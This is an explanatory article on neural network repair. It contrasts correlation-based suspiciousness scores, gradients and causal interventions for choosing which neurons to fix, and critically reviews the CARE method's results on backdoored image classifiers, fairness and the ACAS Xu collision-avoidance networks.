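# Using causal interventions to choose which neurons to repair in a neural network

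## Failures, repairs and interventions in a neural network

Neural network repair means changing some of a trained network's weights to remove a known failure while keeping its correct behaviour. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) collected 36 methods, 72% of which had appeared in software engineering or formal-methods venues. Programmers can often trace a wrong result to the line of code that produced it, but many of a network's thousands or millions of weights contribute to any one output, so the repairer has to decide which to change. In one family of methods, the repairer decides by experiment, forcing a neuron to another value, running the network, and measuring whether the failure gets better or worse.

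### A network small enough to work by hand

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. The first layer holds the input numbers. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and its own constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. This function is commonly ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training fixes the weights and biases, while the activations vary with the input.

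Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, work with an example that has one input x, one output and three hidden ReLU neurons. For x between 0 and 2 the first hidden neuron stays at zero, and what remains fits on three lines:

- h2 = ReLU(x)
- h3 = ReLU(x − 1)
- output = −h2 + h3

Up to x = 1, neuron h3 is inactive and the output is −x. Above x = 1, h3 grows as fast as h2, and the output stays at −1.

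Suppose a user requires the output to lie between −0.8 and 0 for every x from 0 to 2. An input is called passing if the network's output meets this requirement and failing if it doesn't. Here inputs up to 0.8 pass and those above 0.8 fail. Most methods also need a measure of how badly the network fails, called a failure score and written y. Here y can be the distance between the output and the permitted range, which is 0.1 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 1.5.

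### What counts as a failure

Real requirements are messier, and three examples recur throughout the repair literature.

The first concerns ACAS Xu, an anti-collision controller for unmanned aircraft. It takes readings on the speed and direction of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and outputs an advisory such as a hard left turn. According to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), engineers replaced a 2-gigabyte lookup table of advisories with neural networks that take up about 2 megabytes. The networks gave unsafe advice in regions where the original table had not. A typical requirement, in Sotoudeh and Thakur's version, is that the controller never turns the aircraft towards an attacker within a certain distance. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the repair method CARE, measures this failure by the violation rate, the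 share of inputs on which the advisory breaks the rule.

A backdoor is a failure that an attacker plants by slipping altered examples into the training data. The trained network then assigns one target class to any input that carries a particular trigger. Sun and colleagues trained image classifiers, including one for traffic signs, in which the trigger was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, covering around 1% of the image. Such a network behaves normally on clean images, so an ordinary accuracy test will not expose the backdoor. The failing inputs are the images with the square, and the natural measure of the failure is the attack's success rate.

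The last example is a decision that changes with gender. Sun and colleagues use a network that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They require that the probability of the favourable prediction differ by at most 1 percentage point between women and men, a limit they say is probably too strict for real use. The network's difference was 1.3 points. Because the requirement compares two groups, no single record can violate it. To score individual cases, they therefore treat two records that differ only in gender as one input and measure the difference between the network's outputs for the favourable class.

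Users care about rates, but a rate changes only when some prediction flips, so it is poorly suited to inspecting a single neuron. When Sun and colleagues look for responsible neurons, they therefore use the network's numerical score for a class. For backdoors, they use the score of the attacker's target class, where higher is worse. For the aircraft networks, they use the score of the *desirable* class, where higher is better, so reversing its sign gives a failure score in the sense used here.

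### Localization, then a change of weights

You et al. sort repair methods by how much of the network they change. Some retrain the whole model on better-chosen data, some modify a layer, and some change only particular neurons. The last kind typically has two steps. The first, localization, selects the neurons or weights that the repair may change. The second uses search or optimization to look for new values for those weights and leaves the others unchanged.

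One reason to change only a few weights is that retraining the whole network can be slow or impossible. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters that takes days or weeks to train, and add that the original training data may be private or lost by the time someone finds the failure. Training a little further on the failing inputs alone is faster, but it risks drawdown, their term for the loss of correct behaviour the network learned from the larger dataset. Changing fewer weights should reduce that risk. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), the developers of the repair tool NeuRecover give this as their reason for limiting a repair to a small number of weights.

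By itself, the argument shows only what localized repair ought to do. When You and colleagues ran 16 methods under one experimental set-up, the whole-model methods corrected more errors than the neuron-level ones. Localization also faces an objection in principle. Vares and Johnson (2025) argue in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* that a wrong prediction does not come from a single faulty component, because the network's structure, the properties of the data and interactions among many neurons all contribute. Sun and colleagues more or less concede this, writing that a wrong decision could easily be the joint result of all the neurons, but that holding all of them responsible is unlikely to help anyone repair the network. This is a practical defence of localization, and it does not require the failure to have originated in the chosen neurons.

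The small network shows what can go wrong once the choice is made. Here are three repairs that each change one number, with the outputs at four inputs:

| Change | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 | x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 (fails) | −1.0 (fails) |
| Weight from x to h3, from 1 to 2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 (fails) |
| Bias of the output, from 0 to 0.3 | 0.2 (fails) | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
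| Weight from h2 to the output, from −1 to −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.25 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur use the first of these changes to explain why the effect of changing a weight is hard to predict. Doubling the weight makes h3 climb more steeply, but also start earlier, at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. Someone who found the failure at 0.9 and checked the repair only there would think it had worked, but the network still fails at 1.5, now on the other side of the band. Raising the output's bias fixes every failing input in the range, but pushes the output out of the band for every input below 0.3. Halving the weight from h2 works across the whole range.

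So a repair can fail because the failure persists on inputs that the repairer did not use, or because correct behaviour breaks. *RepTran* (2026), on a repair method for transformer models, has a measure for each. The repair rate is the fraction of the targeted misclassifications that the repair corrects, and the break rate is the fraction of originally correct inputs that the changed model gets wrong. Both come from test inputs kept apart from the ones that guided the repair. You and colleagues write the second quantity as a conditional probability, for a model M, its repaired version M′ and the true label c:

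P( M′(x) ≠ c | M(x) = c )

Test inputs should be kept separate from the inputs used for repair, but You and colleagues found earlier evaluations that had used part of the test set to make the repair. The separation matters because failures tend to affect groups of similar inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a classifier of handwritten digits whose accuracy falls from 96.5% to 20% when fog covers the images. A user who repairs it on a hundred foggy digits presumably wants it to work in thinner and thicker fog too.

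They also ask that the repaired network behave *the same* as before on inputs unlike the failing ones, which is stricter than asking that the repair break nothing. The last repair in the table breaks nothing, but it would not satisfy a strict reading of this requirement because it changes the output on nearly every passing input.

### Seeing and doing

A repairer can try everything in a network with three hidden neurons, but needs evidence about where to look in a larger one. The obvious approach is to look at which neurons are active when the network fails, but a neuron can be active during a failure and still be making it smaller. In the small network, h3 is active only when x exceeds 1, and the network fails on all of those inputs, whereas h2 is active on both passing and failing inputs. This pattern, which a suspiciousness score would quantify, points to h3. However, forcing h3 to zero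 at x = 1.5 lowers the output from −1 to −1.5 and raises the failure score from 0.2 to 0.7, so the activity of h3 was reducing the failure.

Statisticians know this problem from medicine. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical population in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if everybody took the drug and 40% if nobody did, so the drug does harm on average. It looks beneficial because patients with a natural resistance to the disease tend to show a symptom, and doctors prescribe the drug mostly to people with that symptom. Many of the treated patients would therefore have survived without it.

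To keep the two kinds of question apart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the structural causal model. It has four parts:

- endogenous variables, whose values the model accounts for;
- exogenous variables, the outside noise or background conditions that the model leaves unexplained;
- one function for each endogenous variable, which sets its value from some of the other variables and the noise;
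- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

The functions only run from cause to effect. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) gives the example of a disease x and a symptom y, with y = βx + u, where u is everything else that affects the symptom. The equation assigns a value to y, much like a line in a program. We can solve it for x, but suppressing the symptom does not cure the disease.

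An intervention, written do(X = b), replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant b and leaves every other function unchanged. The average of Y under do(X = b) can therefore differ from the average of Y among cases where X happened to equal b. In the example, the survival rate is 25% when treatment is set by intervention and 74% among the cases that happened to be treated.

Predicting the result of an intervention is difficult in medicine because nobody can write down the functions. In a randomized trial, researchers physically carry out the intervention. Without a trial, they must infer its result from records of what doctors and patients chose to do, and Pearl argues that such an inference always depends on some causal assumption that cannot be tested with those records.

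### The network as its own causal model

For a neural network, the functions are stored in a file. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, state as a proposition that every feed-forward network has a matching structural causal model. The neurons are the endogenous variables, each neuron's function is its weighted sum followed by its activation function, and outside noise enters only through the input layer. A recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself, must first be unrolled in time, because the model may not contain loops. The small network already has this form. Its input x is drawn at random, and then h2, h3, the output and the failure score are computed in order. The intervention do(h3 = 0) replaces the line h3 = ReLU(x − 1) with h3 = 0, and the remaining lines run as usual.

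The effect of any neuron on any given input can therefore be computed. Bareinboim and colleagues note in a footnote that anyone who has the mechanisms can get the causal information by simulating them, which they think is feasible in Newtonian physics but mostly hopeless where people are involved. It is also feasible in neural networks. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) likewise contrasts interventions in the real world, which test a causal model that nobody knows yet, with interventions on single neurons, which only reproduce an architecture the engineer already has. The engineer still does not know how large each neuron's effect on the failure is, and runs the experiments to measure it.

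In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also treat a language model with 7 billion parameters as a causal model of its own computation. They do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason about causes, and they note that how far either happens is still poorly understood. Their approach does not depend on either, so it applies even to a network that has learned a spurious correlation.

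The effect of do(h3 = 0) at x = 1.5 can be computed exactly, but its average over all the inputs the network will receive must still be estimated. That average depends on which inputs those are, and in practice the repairer works from a sample.

The larger difference is between an intervention and a repair. Forcing h2 to 1 brings the output at x = 1.5 to −0.5, which is inside the band. The same intervention at x = 0.1 gives −1, so an input that used to pass now fails. Halving the weight from h2 to the output avoids this because it acts like do(h2 = 0.75) at x = 1.5 but like do(h2 = 0.05) at x = 0.1. Forcing a neuron to a constant can show that the failure responds to that neuron, but only testing the repaired network can show whether a change to the neuron's weights removes the failure without breaking the passing inputs.

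## Correlation scores, gradients and interventions compared

The neuron h3 in the small network was active only on failing inputs, yet forcing it to zero made the failure worse. Besides recording a neuron's activity or intervening to force it to a new value, a repairer can compute a gradient, the rate at which the failure score changes as the activation changes slightly. Recording activity takes one run of the network per input, and gradients take one further backward pass, so both need far less computation than intervening on every neuron in turn. Recorded activity and gradients go wrong for different reasons, which Sun and colleagues do not distinguish when they argue for interventions.

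### A perfect score for an irrelevant neuron

Suspiciousness scores come from software debugging, where a tool counts how often each line of a program runs in passing and in failing tests. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, carried them over to neurons, by their own account for the first time. They treat a neuron as active on an input if its activation exceeds a threshold, and then count inputs of four kinds:

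- af: the neuron is active and the network fails;
- as: the neuron is active and the network passes;
- nf: the neuron is not active and the network fails;
- ns: the neuron is not active and the network passes.

One of the scores they borrowed is called Ochiai:

Ochiai = af / √((af + nf) × (af + as))

The first bracket is the number of failing inputs and the second is the number of inputs on which the neuron is active. The score is 1 if the neuron is active on every failing input and on no others, and 0 if it is never active on a failing input.

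Now take a network with one input a, two hidden neurons and a failure score y:

- h1 = ReLU(a)
- h2 = ReLU(a − 1)
- y = ReLU(h1 − 1)

No weight leads from h2 to y. An input fails if y is above zero, and the repairer has 100 inputs:

| Number of inputs | a | h1 | h2 | y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | fail |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | pass |

With a threshold of zero, h1 is active on the 20 failing inputs and on 30 passing ones, so its score is 20 / √(20 × 50) = 0.63. Neuron h2 is active only on the 20 failing inputs, so its score is 20 / √(20 × 20) = 1.00. But ablating h1, here by setting it to zero, gives y = 0 on all 100 inputs and fixes all 20 failures, while ablating h2 fixes none of them.

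Switching to another formula doesn't help. Tarantula, which compares the share of failing inputs on which a neuron is active with the share of passing inputs on which it is active, gives h1 a score of 0.73 and h2 a score of 1.00. Barinel, the share of inputs activating a neuron that fail, gives 0.40 and 1.00. Both neurons are active on the same failing inputs, but h2 is active on fewer passing ones. Any score that falls as the number of passing inputs on which a neuron is active rises, other counts being equal, will therefore rank h2 first.

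### The input as a common cause

The input a affects h2, and it also affects y through h1. Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021), in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*, describe this as confounding, the bias that arises when a third variable causes both the supposed cause and the outcome. With arrows pointing from cause to effect, the path is h2 ← a → h1 → y. Because of this path, h2 is perfectly associated with failure even though h2 does not affect y.

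Küçük and colleagues found the same problem in a real bug in Google's Closure compiler, where one condition had "<" in place of "≤". That condition affects both whether the lines below it run and whether the program fails, so the correct lines below it also look suspicious. Two of 6,050 tests failed. Ochiai gave the faulty condition the same score as 23 other variables and ranked it 17th, while a method that adjusts for the common cause ranked it fifth. When they left the faulty condition out of the adjustment for a correct loop condition, the correct condition rose above the faulty one in the ranking.

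The simplest form of adjustment compares only cases in which the common cause had the same value. A repairer cannot adjust for a network's input this way. Every input with a = 2 gives h2 = 1, so there are no cases with h2 = 0 to compare. Adjustment requires such cases, a condition statisticians call positivity. Küçük and colleagues train a model to predict the outcomes that did not occur, but a repairer can run the neural network itself with h2 forced to zero.

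Evidence from ordinary software suggests that removing confounding is worthwhile. *ACDC* (2017) credits Baah, Podgurski and Harrold with the first causal suspiciousness score, which improved on correlation scores in a test on 168 faulty versions of nine programs. Küçük and colleagues report a substantial advantage on 800 versions with real faults. But *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022), a survey of 25 papers, found that almost all of them reported beating their own benchmarks, and raised the possibility of publication bias. These studies also looked for a known faulty line, which a neural network seldom has.

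Eniser and colleagues had no such line, and they tested their scores by changing images rather than neurons. They slightly altered correctly classified images to raise the activations of the most suspicious neurons, then checked whether the network still classified the images correctly. For one digit classifier, accuracy fell to 20% on images targeting ten neurons chosen by Ochiai, compared with 75% for ten random neurons.

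In the 100-input network, this test would identify h2 as a cause of failure, because changing the input can raise h2 only by pushing a above 1, which also raises h1 and makes the network fail. Eniser and colleagues noticed that their altered images often raised other suspicious neurons they had not targeted. Their result shows that the association between these neurons and failure holds on new images, but it doesn't show which of the neurons contribute to failure.

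### Correct patterns and suspicious paths

In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) use decision-tree learning to find, for each class, a pattern of neurons switched on or off in one layer that correctly classified inputs share. They prefer the pattern that covers the most inputs. They then compare the neurons' states on each failing input with the pattern for its correct class, and mark every neuron whose state differs.

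For each weight leading into a marked neuron, the method takes the absolute value of the weight times the activation it carries. The weight's score is the average of this value over failing inputs minus its average over passing inputs. A constraint solver then looks for small changes to the highest-scoring weights that restore the pattern.

Usman and colleagues give an example of a network with two neurons in its second hidden layer. On correctly classified inputs of class 0, the first neuron is off and the second is on. The input (1.5, 2) belongs to class 0 but switches both neurons on, and the network assigns it to class 1. Changing one weight into the first neuron from −1.5 to −1.9 switches that neuron off and corrects the classification. Another misclassified input, (0.6, 1), produces the same on/off states as a correctly classified input of its class. Comparing the states therefore identifies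 no neuron to repair, so Usman and colleagues change a weight in the last layer instead.

This way of marking neurons still relies on observation, and it leads to the same mistake. In the 100-input network, the pattern "h2 off" fits all 80 passing inputs and no failing ones, so the comparison would mark h2. In an intermediate layer, the solver also uses the pattern as its target instead of the correct output. It could therefore meet its constraints by switching h2 off while all 20 failures remained, and the repairer would find out only after running the repaired network. The score for weights is better justified, because activation times weight is how much the receiving neuron's sum would decrease if the weight were zero.

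Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, filter neurons before scoring them for suspiciousness. Their method, NP-SBFL, first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the network's score for a class among the neurons, working backwards through the layers. Each neuron's share is passed to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to activation times weight, so the shares in every layer add up to the original score. The critical neurons in a layer are the smallest set whose combined shares exceed a chosen fraction of that score (0.7 in the experiments). NP-SBFL computes Tarantula, Ochiai or Barinel scores for the critical neurons, takes the k most suspicious in each layer, and links them into a path through the network.

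The filter would remove h2, since a neuron with no outgoing weight receives no share. So a method can avoid this particular false lead without intervention if it uses the weights as well as the activations. The ranking of the remaining neurons again depends on how often their activity coincides with failure.

Hashemifar and colleagues also tested their choices by altering images, but they activated the suspicious neurons one layer after another. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75% with Tarantula, against 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai. When they chose paths by the same method but activated all the neurons at once, the rate with Ochiai was 60.61%. Because the rate depends so much on how the images were made, it is weak evidence about which neurons to repair.

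### A gradient is a very small intervention

Sun and colleagues reject gradient-based methods because, they argue, these methods rely on "statistical correlations", whereas repair requires finding the neurons that cause the defect. This criticism is correct for Ochiai but not for gradients.

A gradient can be computed from a single input, where there is nothing to correlate. The calculation leaves the earlier layers and the other neurons in the same layer as they are, and works out how the later neurons respond to a tiny change in h. That is an intervention with a very small ε:

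∂y/∂h = the limit, as ε → 0, of [ y under do(h = h + ε) − y ] / ε

Chattopadhyay and colleagues, whose causal model Sun and colleagues build on, derive this relation for input neurons. They treat the gradient as a special case of the individual causal effect, which is the difference an intervention makes to the output for a single input. On the 20 failing inputs above, the gradient of y is 1 for h1 and 0 for h2. If gradients measured correlation, the gradient for h2 could not be zero, because h2 is active exactly when the network fails.

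The weakness of gradients is that they are local. Suppose that y = min(1, h1), that the network fails when y reaches 1, and that h1 = 2 on some input. Moving h1 slightly leaves y at 1, so the gradient is 0, even though setting h1 to 0 brings y to 0 and removes the failure. This problem is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show that the gradient can be 0 for an input that matters.

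Gradients can also overestimate the effect of an intervention. If y = ReLU(h1 − 1) and h1 = 2, the gradient is 1, which implies that setting h1 to zero will lower y by 2. But y falls by only 1, because it reaches zero when h1 = 1 and stays there.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. This method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual value, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. For y = min(1, h1), with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and zero between 1 and 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much y falls under do(h1 = 0). The calculation typically takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

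Integrated gradients exactly match the effect of an ablation when only one neuron changes, but the two can differ when several change together. For min(x1, x2) with x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole output to x1 and nothing to x2, yet setting x2 alone to zero also lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients still have a causal meaning, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes as an average of limiting causal effects along the line from the baseline to the input.

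*Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of work on the inner structure of networks, correctly points out that gradient explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them. A gradient does give the causal effect of a small change, though it leaves the effect of a large one unknown, so the survey goes too far when it also says that these methods cannot directly provide causal explanations.

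How much this matters in practice depends on the network and the size of the change. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shifted each input of a transformer by one standard deviation and compared the average effect on its predictions with gradient-based scores. The two were highly correlated on both linear and nonlinear data, though more closely on linear data. This supports using gradients, but the experiment changed inputs rather than hidden neurons, and setting a neuron to zero can be a much larger change than one standard deviation.

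### The argument for interventions

Without the mistaken claim about gradients, the case for choosing neurons by intervention runs like this:

1. A repair has to change the failure score, so the repairer wants neurons through which a change can reach it.
2. The same input drives all the neurons, so a neuron can be active on every failing input and have no effect on the failure.
3. An intervention cuts the neuron's dependence on the input, so any change in y is an effect of that neuron.
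4. A gradient measures an effect too, but only that of a small change, and removing a failure may take a large one.
5. Neurons with large effects under intervention are therefore better places to change weights.

The common cause and saturation examples support the middle of this argument well enough, but its beginning has a gap. In a fully connected layer, the missing weight from h2 to y is a weight of zero, and a repair may change it. Setting it to −1 makes y equal to ReLU(h1 − h2 − 1), which is zero on all 100 inputs. Although h2 has no effect on the failure, it is a good place to repair it, because h2 is active on exactly the inputs that need correcting. Ablation can find the neurons that currently contribute to a failure, but it cannot show what a neuron could do with a new outgoing weight.

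Whether a repair needs a large change depends on the failure. An input just on the wrong side of a decision boundary may need only a small correction, for which a gradient is enough. The conclusion also assumes that the new weights will move the neuron in roughly the way the intervention did. Whether they do depends on the value the repairer forced the neuron to take. Sun and colleagues did get better repairs on average with their causal selection than with gradients, though their explanation for this result does not hold.

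Interventions also take far more computation than activity records or gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that they need one forward pass per component, or 2ⁿ passes to test every combination of n components. The traffic-sign classifier that Sun and colleagues repaired has 107,595 neurons, so ablating each of them on 1,000 images would take more than 100 million forward passes. Recording the neurons' activity on those images would take 1,000 forward passes, and computing gradients would take 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes.

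A correlation score works as well as an intervention when the neurons most active during failures also cause them. This can be confirmed with a few ablations but not from the activity record alone. In the 100-input network, a repairer who ablated the two highest-scoring neurons would discard h2 and keep h1, which would take two interventions per input. For neurons in the last hidden layer, ablations are unnecessary if the failure score is a plain weighted sum of their activations, because setting a neuron to zero just subtracts its activation times its outgoing weight from the score. Elsewhere, the shortlist has to be long enough to include causes with low correlation scores. A neuron active on all 100 inputs would get an Ochiai score of only 0.45 even if it were the sole cause of the failures.

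## Average causal effect and the CARE repair method

CARE, a repair method from 2022, scores hidden neurons through causal interventions that force them to chosen values. It then selects the top 10% and searches for new weights for those neurons alone. According to Sun and colleagues, earlier causal analyses of networks had mostly measured how inputs, rather than hidden neurons, affect predictions.

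### The average effect of forcing a neuron

Forcing a neuron to a value changes the failure score by a different amount on each input, so a repairer needs an average. For a cause that is either present or absent, statisticians define the average causal effect (ACE) as

ACE = E[ y | do(x = 1) ] − E[ y | do(x = 0) ]

where E is the average over the population. In the earlier drug example, the average causal effect on survival is 25% − 40%, or −15 percentage points.

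A neuron can take any value in a range, so it has no obvious pair of values to compare. Sun and colleagues define a neuron's causal attribution with a single term:

E[ y | do(h = b) ]

To estimate the expected value of y when h is held at b, CARE runs the network on a sample of inputs with h fixed at that value and averages y. As before, for backdoors and the aircraft networks, y is a class score. For fairness, y is the absolute gap between the scores of two records that differ only in the protected attribute (gender, age or race). For backdoors, the inputs can be clean images or images with the trigger.

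The work grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The census network has 139, of which 13 are inputs and presumably 2 are outputs, leaving 124 hidden neurons. CARE generated 12,400 samples to score them, about 100 per neuron, and took 120 seconds on a dual-core computer.

In the image classifiers, Sun and colleagues score only the dense (fully connected) layers near the output, because the earlier, convolutional layers tend to pick up local features such as edges and textures. Skipping those earlier layers let them score neurons in the large traffic-sign classifier in 80 seconds, but it also ruled out most of the network before they made any intervention.

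### Which value, and compared with what?

The attribution depends on b, but the description of CARE gives no rule for choosing b or for combining the results at several values into one rank. The GitHub repository *care*, released by sunbingsmu, has a separate causal-analysis script for each backdoor and aircraft network, but the accompanying description gives no rule for b either. The best clue is in a later paper by the same group, *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which describes CARE's score as an average over sampled values of b.

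Chattopadhyay and colleagues, whose work on input neurons CARE extends to hidden ones, do give a rule, and they also subtract a baseline:

ACE at b = E[ y | do(x = b) ] − baseline

The baseline is the average of the first term over all the values x might take. Without better information, this average treats every value between the neuron's lowest and highest as equally likely. If forcing x to different values never changes the average of y, the effect is zero at every b.

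The difference is easy to see in the 100-input network, where y = ReLU(h1 − 1) and h2 has no effect on y. Without intervention, the failure score averages 0.2. The last row of the table uses the score from the 2024 paper, which is the absolute change in average y after adding 1 to the neuron's activation.

| Score | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| CARE, b = 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| CARE, b = the neuron's highest value | 1.00 | 0.20 |
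| CARE, averaged over the neuron's range | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues, b = the neuron's highest value | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Sun and colleagues (2024) | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Under CARE's definition, the irrelevant neuron h2 scores 0.20 for every value of b, because the network still fails on 20 of the 100 inputs. At b = 0, h2 outranks h1, because forcing h1 to zero removes every failure and gives h1 the lowest possible score. Averaging over b puts h1 slightly ahead. If the network had failed on 30 inputs instead of 20, h2 would have scored 0.30 and ranked first.

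Subtracting the network's ordinary failure score from every attribution would not change their order, because the score is the same for every neuron, but it would show which neurons have any effect. In a large network, most attributions probably lie close to the ordinary score. A neuron's attribution is above that score if forcing the neuron to b worsens the failure, and below it if doing so reduces the failure. Ranking attributions from highest to lowest finds only the neurons that worsen the failure, while ranking them by distance from the ordinary score would find both kinds.

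For a backdoor, the first kind may well be the right one. A neuron that responds to the trigger is quiet on clean images, and forcing it up raises the score of the target class. Fairness is different. Suppose that one hidden neuron carries gender and another carries everything else:

- h1 = ReLU(g), where g is 0 for one gender and 1 for the other;
- h2 = ReLU(z), where z is some other feature;
- score = h1 + h2.

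Two records that differ only in g get scores that differ by 1. Holding h1 at any constant removes this gap, so its attribution is 0, while holding h2 at any constant leaves the gap unchanged, so its attribution is 1. If "top 10%" means the largest attributions, CARE would select h2 and miss the only neuron that causes the unfairness. Subtracting the average over b doesn't help, because neither result varies with b and both neurons would get zero. Comparing each result with the network running normally does work, giving a change of −1 for h1 and 0 for h2. In real networks, forcing one neuron can also make later ones more or less sensitive to gender, but the example shows that the definition must specify a comparison as well as a value for b.

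Chattopadhyay and colleagues' evidence for their interventional score comes from network inputs. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences whose class depends on the first three numbers. Their score gave the third number no effect, whereas integrated gradients gave it a positive one. They then replaced each number in turn with random noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, the second changed 9, and the third changed none. The network had learned to classify the sequences without the third number, so the interventional score was correct.

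They also use a shortcut that does not carry over well to ReLU networks. Running the network on many samples for every value of b is slow, so they approximate the average output from the average input μ:

E[ f ] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr( ∇²f(μ) · Cov )

The second term uses the variances and covariances of the inputs to correct for the curvature of f. The derivation assumes smooth activation functions. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere and the formula returns the output at the average input. In the 100-input network, y is 0 at the average input of 0.7, so the formula gives 0, but the true average of y is 0.2. CARE's plain sampling is slower but avoids this error.

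### Searching for new weights

Once it has its neurons, CARE looks for new weights with particle swarm optimization, a search method modelled on flocks of birds and schools of fish. Each of 20 particles is a complete set of candidate values for the selected weights. At every step, a particle's velocity v and position x change as follows:

v ← 0.8v + r1(p − x) + r2(g − x)

x ← x + v

Here p is the best position that this particle has found, g is the best that any particle has found, and r1 and r2 are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. The particle therefore keeps some of its old direction but also moves towards both positions. According to Sun and colleagues, all particles start at the original weights with zero velocity. If they did, they would never move, because p, g and x would be identical. The implementation presumably scatters them a little.

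A particle's position is better if it has a lower value of

fitness = (1 − α) · misbehaviour + α · (1 − accuracy)

Misbehaviour is the backdoor's success rate, the violation rate or, for fairness, the share of paired records for which the prediction flips. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy matters. Losing one point of accuracy is acceptable only if misbehaviour falls by more than four points at α = 0.8, or by more than a ninth of a point at α = 0.1.

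The search stops when the network meets the requirement, when ten consecutive steps bring no improvement, or after 100 steps. CARE then rejects the result if accuracy has dropped by more than 3 points, in which case the user is supposed to raise α and try again.

Sun and colleagues follow the census network through the whole procedure. It started with a difference of 1.30 points between women and men. A few neurons had attributions that stood out, among them the eleventh neuron in the third hidden layer and the third neuron in the fifth. CARE took the top 13 neurons, set α to 0.8, and stopped at the 17th step, after ten steps without improvement. The difference fell by 46%, to 0.70 points. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.86, which means about two more wrong predictions for every hundred people.

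The procedure measures unfairness in three ways. Localization uses the difference between two numerical scores, the search uses flipped predictions, and the requirement concerns the difference in rates between women and men. If the other features have the same distribution for both groups, the difference in rates can't exceed the share of flipped pairs, but it can be much smaller because flips in favour of women cancel flips in favour of men. CARE meets this condition by sampling the features as if they were independent. In real census records they aren't, so the 1.30 points may differ from the gap among actual people.

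### Results on nine networks

The fairness experiments covered three networks and six combinations of network and protected attribute. The other two networks predict whether a person's credit is good and whether a bank's client will subscribe to a term deposit. Sun and colleagues report these results, with unfairness in percentage points:

| Network, attribute | Unfairness before | Unfairness after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
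|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 4.31 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Census, age | 3.31 | 2.30 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Census, gender | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Credit, age | 6.59 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit, gender | 5.24 | 3.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bank, age | 5.44 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Sun and colleagues count all six repairs as successful. Unfairness fell by 62% on average, but only three of the six ended up within the 1-point limit. All six ended up within the 5-point limit that Sun and colleagues consider realistic, which three had exceeded before repair. The credit network's perfect accuracy on a dataset of only 1,000 people suggests that they measured it on records used to train the network, so it is weak evidence of how those repairs would affect accuracy for new applicants.

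The results depend a good deal on α, which Sun and colleagues set separately for each repair after trying values from 0.1 to 0.9. For the bank network, unfairness fell to 0.1 points at α = 0.1 but only to 3.68 at α = 0.9. Lowering α to 0.2 for the census network reduced accuracy by 5 points. Vares and Johnson name this trade-off and the amount of computation the particle swarm requires as CARE's two limitations.

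The results are far better for backdoors. The attack's success rate fell from over 98% to zero on the traffic-sign and handwritten-digit classifiers, and from 99.8% to 0.07% on a classifier of fashion items. Accuracy dropped by less than half a percentage point on the first two classifiers and rose slightly on the third.

There are two reasons to discount these figures somewhat. First, Sun and colleagues assumed that the defender does not know the trigger, so they reconstructed one from the network and used it to measure the success rate. The reconstruction doesn't look exactly like the original white square, so a success rate of zero with it does not guarantee zero with the real trigger. Second, the search computed its success rates on test images with the trigger added, and the final evaluation used the test images too, so the results don't measure how well the repair works on new images.

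The last three networks are among the 45 that make up ACAS Xu, and each violates a different safety property. Sun and colleagues sampled 10,000 violating inputs per network, so the violation rate on these inputs was 100% before the repair. After the repair, it was 0.65% for the first network, 0% for the second and 0.01% for the third. The repaired networks produced no violations on another 10,000 inputs that each network had originally handled correctly.

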